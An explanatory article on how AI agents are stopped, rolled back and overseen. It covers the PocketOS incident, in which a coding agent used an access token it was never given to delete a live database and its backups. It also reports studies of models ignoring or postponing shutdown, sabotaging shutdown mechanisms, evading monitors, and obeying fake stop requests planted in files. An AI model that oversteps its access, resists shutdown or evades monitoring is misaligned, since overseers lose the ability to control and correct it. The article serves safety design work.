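Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. Making them expire is a useful backup because, like a battery going flat, expiry works even if everything else has failed. It doesn't help if software renews the credential automatically, or if the agent has already used it to create another account.

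### An agent halted halfway through moving a database

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each original after copying it. If a supervisor stops it after 6,000, the new database holds 6,000 records and the old one 4,000, and a website that reads from only one of them can't find the rest. Letting the agent finish might have done less harm, unless it was corrupting the records as it copied them.

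Chemical plants have the same problem. Perez explains that a running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Standards for machinery therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

The database move is much safer if the agent first copies everything, staff check the copy, the website then switches over in one step, and someone deletes the originals a week later. Stopping the agent at any point before the switch leaves the old database complete. This is harder if customers change their addresses during the copying, because the changes have to reach both databases. For smaller jobs, a database can treat a group of changes as one transaction and make either all of them or none.

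Some work can't be arranged this way, and the agent has to reach a safe point before it stops. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard stop signal that lets an agent complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". An unfinished task is not a valid reason to continue. The weakness is that the agent decides what the minimal step is. Developers can avoid this by fixing the stopping points in the program that runs the agent, for example after every 100 records.

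### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system at a known moment, and rollback means returning to it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's surroundings, such as its files, and its record of what it has done. If the system restored only the files, the agent would continue as though its later changes still existed. The system also keeps information from the abandoned attempt, which should help the agent avoid repeating the mistake.

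Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can't reverse what has happened on somebody else's computer. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent pays a man who then deliberately crashes it through a service he controls. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays him again under a new reference number, and the bank accepts this as a separate transaction. The paper's survey of 12 agent frameworks found none that guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once. Keeping a log of completed payments outside the checkpoint would help prevent repeat payments.

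When an agent can't undo an action, it may be able to compensate for it, as a refund compensates for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and carries out these actions in reverse order if the work fails. Compensation may not fully restore the original state, since a refund doesn't cover an overdraft fee that the payment caused.

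Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. An email fails the last condition once somebody reads it. They rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 outside the safest class, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to reverse. These ratings are a draft. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 new ratings matched the old ones and 67 were stricter.

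Rollback can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the later edit. A method that compared the versions kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping ones unresolved. Similarly, a company that restores Friday's database on Monday to undo an agent's mistake may lose every order placed over the weekend.

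### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for a fix without asking anyone. It found an access token in an unrelated file and apparently used it to delete the database. The deletion took nine seconds.

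Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command erased the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. It is less clear how much data PocketOS lost for good. Computing describes the loss of months of consumer data, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the hosting company, Railway, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. Both reports rely largely on Crane's own post, so they amount to one account.

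A person watching the agent with a stop button could not have prevented this. A time limit on the run would have helped only if it had happened to expire first. An expiry date on the forgotten token might have prevented it. The backups failed as a fail-safe because the command that destroyed the database could also reach them, much as the same damage disabled both the main fuze and the self-destruct mechanism in some M85 bomblets. A backup under a separate login would have survived.

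An instruction to leave the live system alone is weaker protection. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by Replit had deleted a customer's live database during a declared "code and action freeze".

### When to stop and when to ask

A Harop munition takes about nine seconds to cover the last kilometre of its dive. It can't pause in mid-air, but software can hold a deletion for a day before carrying it out. An agent's designers can therefore largely choose how long an operator has to abort an action, at least if the action can wait. Blocking an attack on a computer network may be too urgent to delay.

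A Harop operator sees a street through a camera, whereas an agent's supervisor may have a complete list of commands and often the model's written reasoning, but far too much of both to read. OpenAI uses software to monitor the work and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI also found the model better at staying within its authorised scope, so it may misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

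An agent may also reach a limit when no supervisor is available. The Department of Defense requires weapons in that position to stop or ask an operator, and this rule would have suited the PocketOS agent well. The agent had run into a problem its instructions didn't cover, the staging task could wait, and Crane could have answered a question.

Asking a person is better when someone can reply in time and the unfinished work can safely be left as it is. Stopping is better when nobody is available, or when the agent may be following an intruder's instructions, because its question could be part of the deception. If stopping immediately would leave a database partly updated, the agent should continue only to the next stopping point its developers have set. As with a Harop loitering munition, the agent should never treat silence as approval.

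An AI agent can wait for a person's approval more easily than a loitering munition can, because the munition uses fuel while it waits. However, a plan the agent made at midnight may be out of date by the time somebody approves it at nine, so the agent should check the facts again before acting.

Frequent requests for permission also tire supervisors, who are then likely to stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that the rule would have required permission about 1.6 times per run. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would have to answer nearly 1,600 requests, which would take 26 hours at a minute each.

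### Do agents stop when someone tells them to?

Munirathinam tested this by asking agents to run a routine server check and sending a halt message after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the message when it was part of a command's output, and when it arrived in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of trials on the same task, so the result depends heavily on the model.

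In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observing what each model did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, combining the seven models with 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

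The models usually stopped. They failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the first two sets without the signature check. In a separate test, they planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. Stopping was the wrong response to these requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

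| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

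A model that obeys readily is also easy for a stranger to switch off if it can't check who sent a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the fake ones, while Fable 5 did roughly the opposite. Perez cites a case outside these tests in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. The signature check helped most models a great deal, but the runs with and without it also differed in other ways, such as the number of interruptions per task.

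Some models continued after the signature proved genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Such cases call for some caution because the researchers had given the models explicit options to postpone or refuse. In 18.5 percent of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option, which looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance.

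The models were especially likely to ignore a warning that they had used 95 percent of their computing budget and must stop immediately. Without the signature check, they ignored it in 31.1 percent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2. In one response, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A budget is therefore a dependable limit only if other software stops the agent when the budget runs out.

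The tests blocked the models' commands and usually recorded only one or two responses, so they could not show whether a model would interfere with the shutdown itself. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues observed such interference in an earlier experiment. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task.

Developers have offered a less alarming explanation that is plausible for some of these failures. The model's instructions may not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing a shutdown comes first, and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. But Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's. If the wording and position of an instruction matter this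 much, an operator can't rely on having found a combination that works.

Stopping the program that runs the model is much more dependable than relying on the model to stop itself. A model can only request an action, and a separate program carries it out. Munirathinam had that program end the run as soon as the halt signal appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23 percent when the agents had to stop voluntarily. The design almost guarantees this result, provided the agent can't alter the program and hasn't started anything elsewhere.

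### When a changed agent needs new tests

The US weapons directive requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially. An agent can change just as much when its owner switches to a new model, adds a tool or alters a setting. The ShutdownMod results suggest that agents should be retested even after small changes. Qwen ignored 0.9 percent of requests on one set of tasks and 11.7 percent on the other, and Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 23 percent to zero when it had the signature check and the accompanying instructions.

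Governments rarely require such tests. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system that is already running. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not define what counts as safe. The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is the closest parallel to the weapons rule, but whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, such as screening job applicants. An agent that tidies a company's databases would probably not qualify.

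In Vietnam, agencies can demand a reassessment after a serious incident, rather than when an agent is given a new tool. The United States has no equivalent for civilian agents. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory approval.

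The developers' own policies are triggered mainly by new models. OpenAI now requires a model like GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of alignment tests before staff can use it internally, and a period of restricted use follows. It also publishes new safety documents for some updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), issued in August 2026, covers updated versions of two models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, continued to use the July versions under the same names. A customer therefore has to know which version an agent runs on before relying on the test results.

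New settings and products get less consistent treatment. In its GPT-5.5 document, quoted by the website 4o4-ai, OpenAI says it generally treated that model's results as "strong proxies" for a version that uses more computing, and tested that version separately only where the difference "could materially impact the relevant risks". Like "substantially" in the weapons directive, "materially" leaves the decision to whoever applies the rule, but here that is the company selling the product. When OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots in September 2026, it added an appendix about them to the existing GPT-6 Astra document. Running continuously is a different use of the same model, and it makes time limits more important.

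Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise in their safety frameworks to delay or withhold a model in some circumstances, but that none of the three frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI does more in practice than its framework requires, though it could drop a practice more easily than a published commitment. Its staff can stop work that the monitors flag, and the company paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards.

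These policies are least likely to catch the addition of a new tool, because the customer usually makes that change. If a company tests an agent that can only suspend accounts and later gives it a function that deletes them, the model and its safety document stay the same, and the developer may never find out. The company could require its own new tests whenever an agent gains a tool, a credential or access to another system, and block the change until the agent passes. Even that rule would not have caught the PocketOS case, where the agent gained access by finding a token that nobody had meant to give it.
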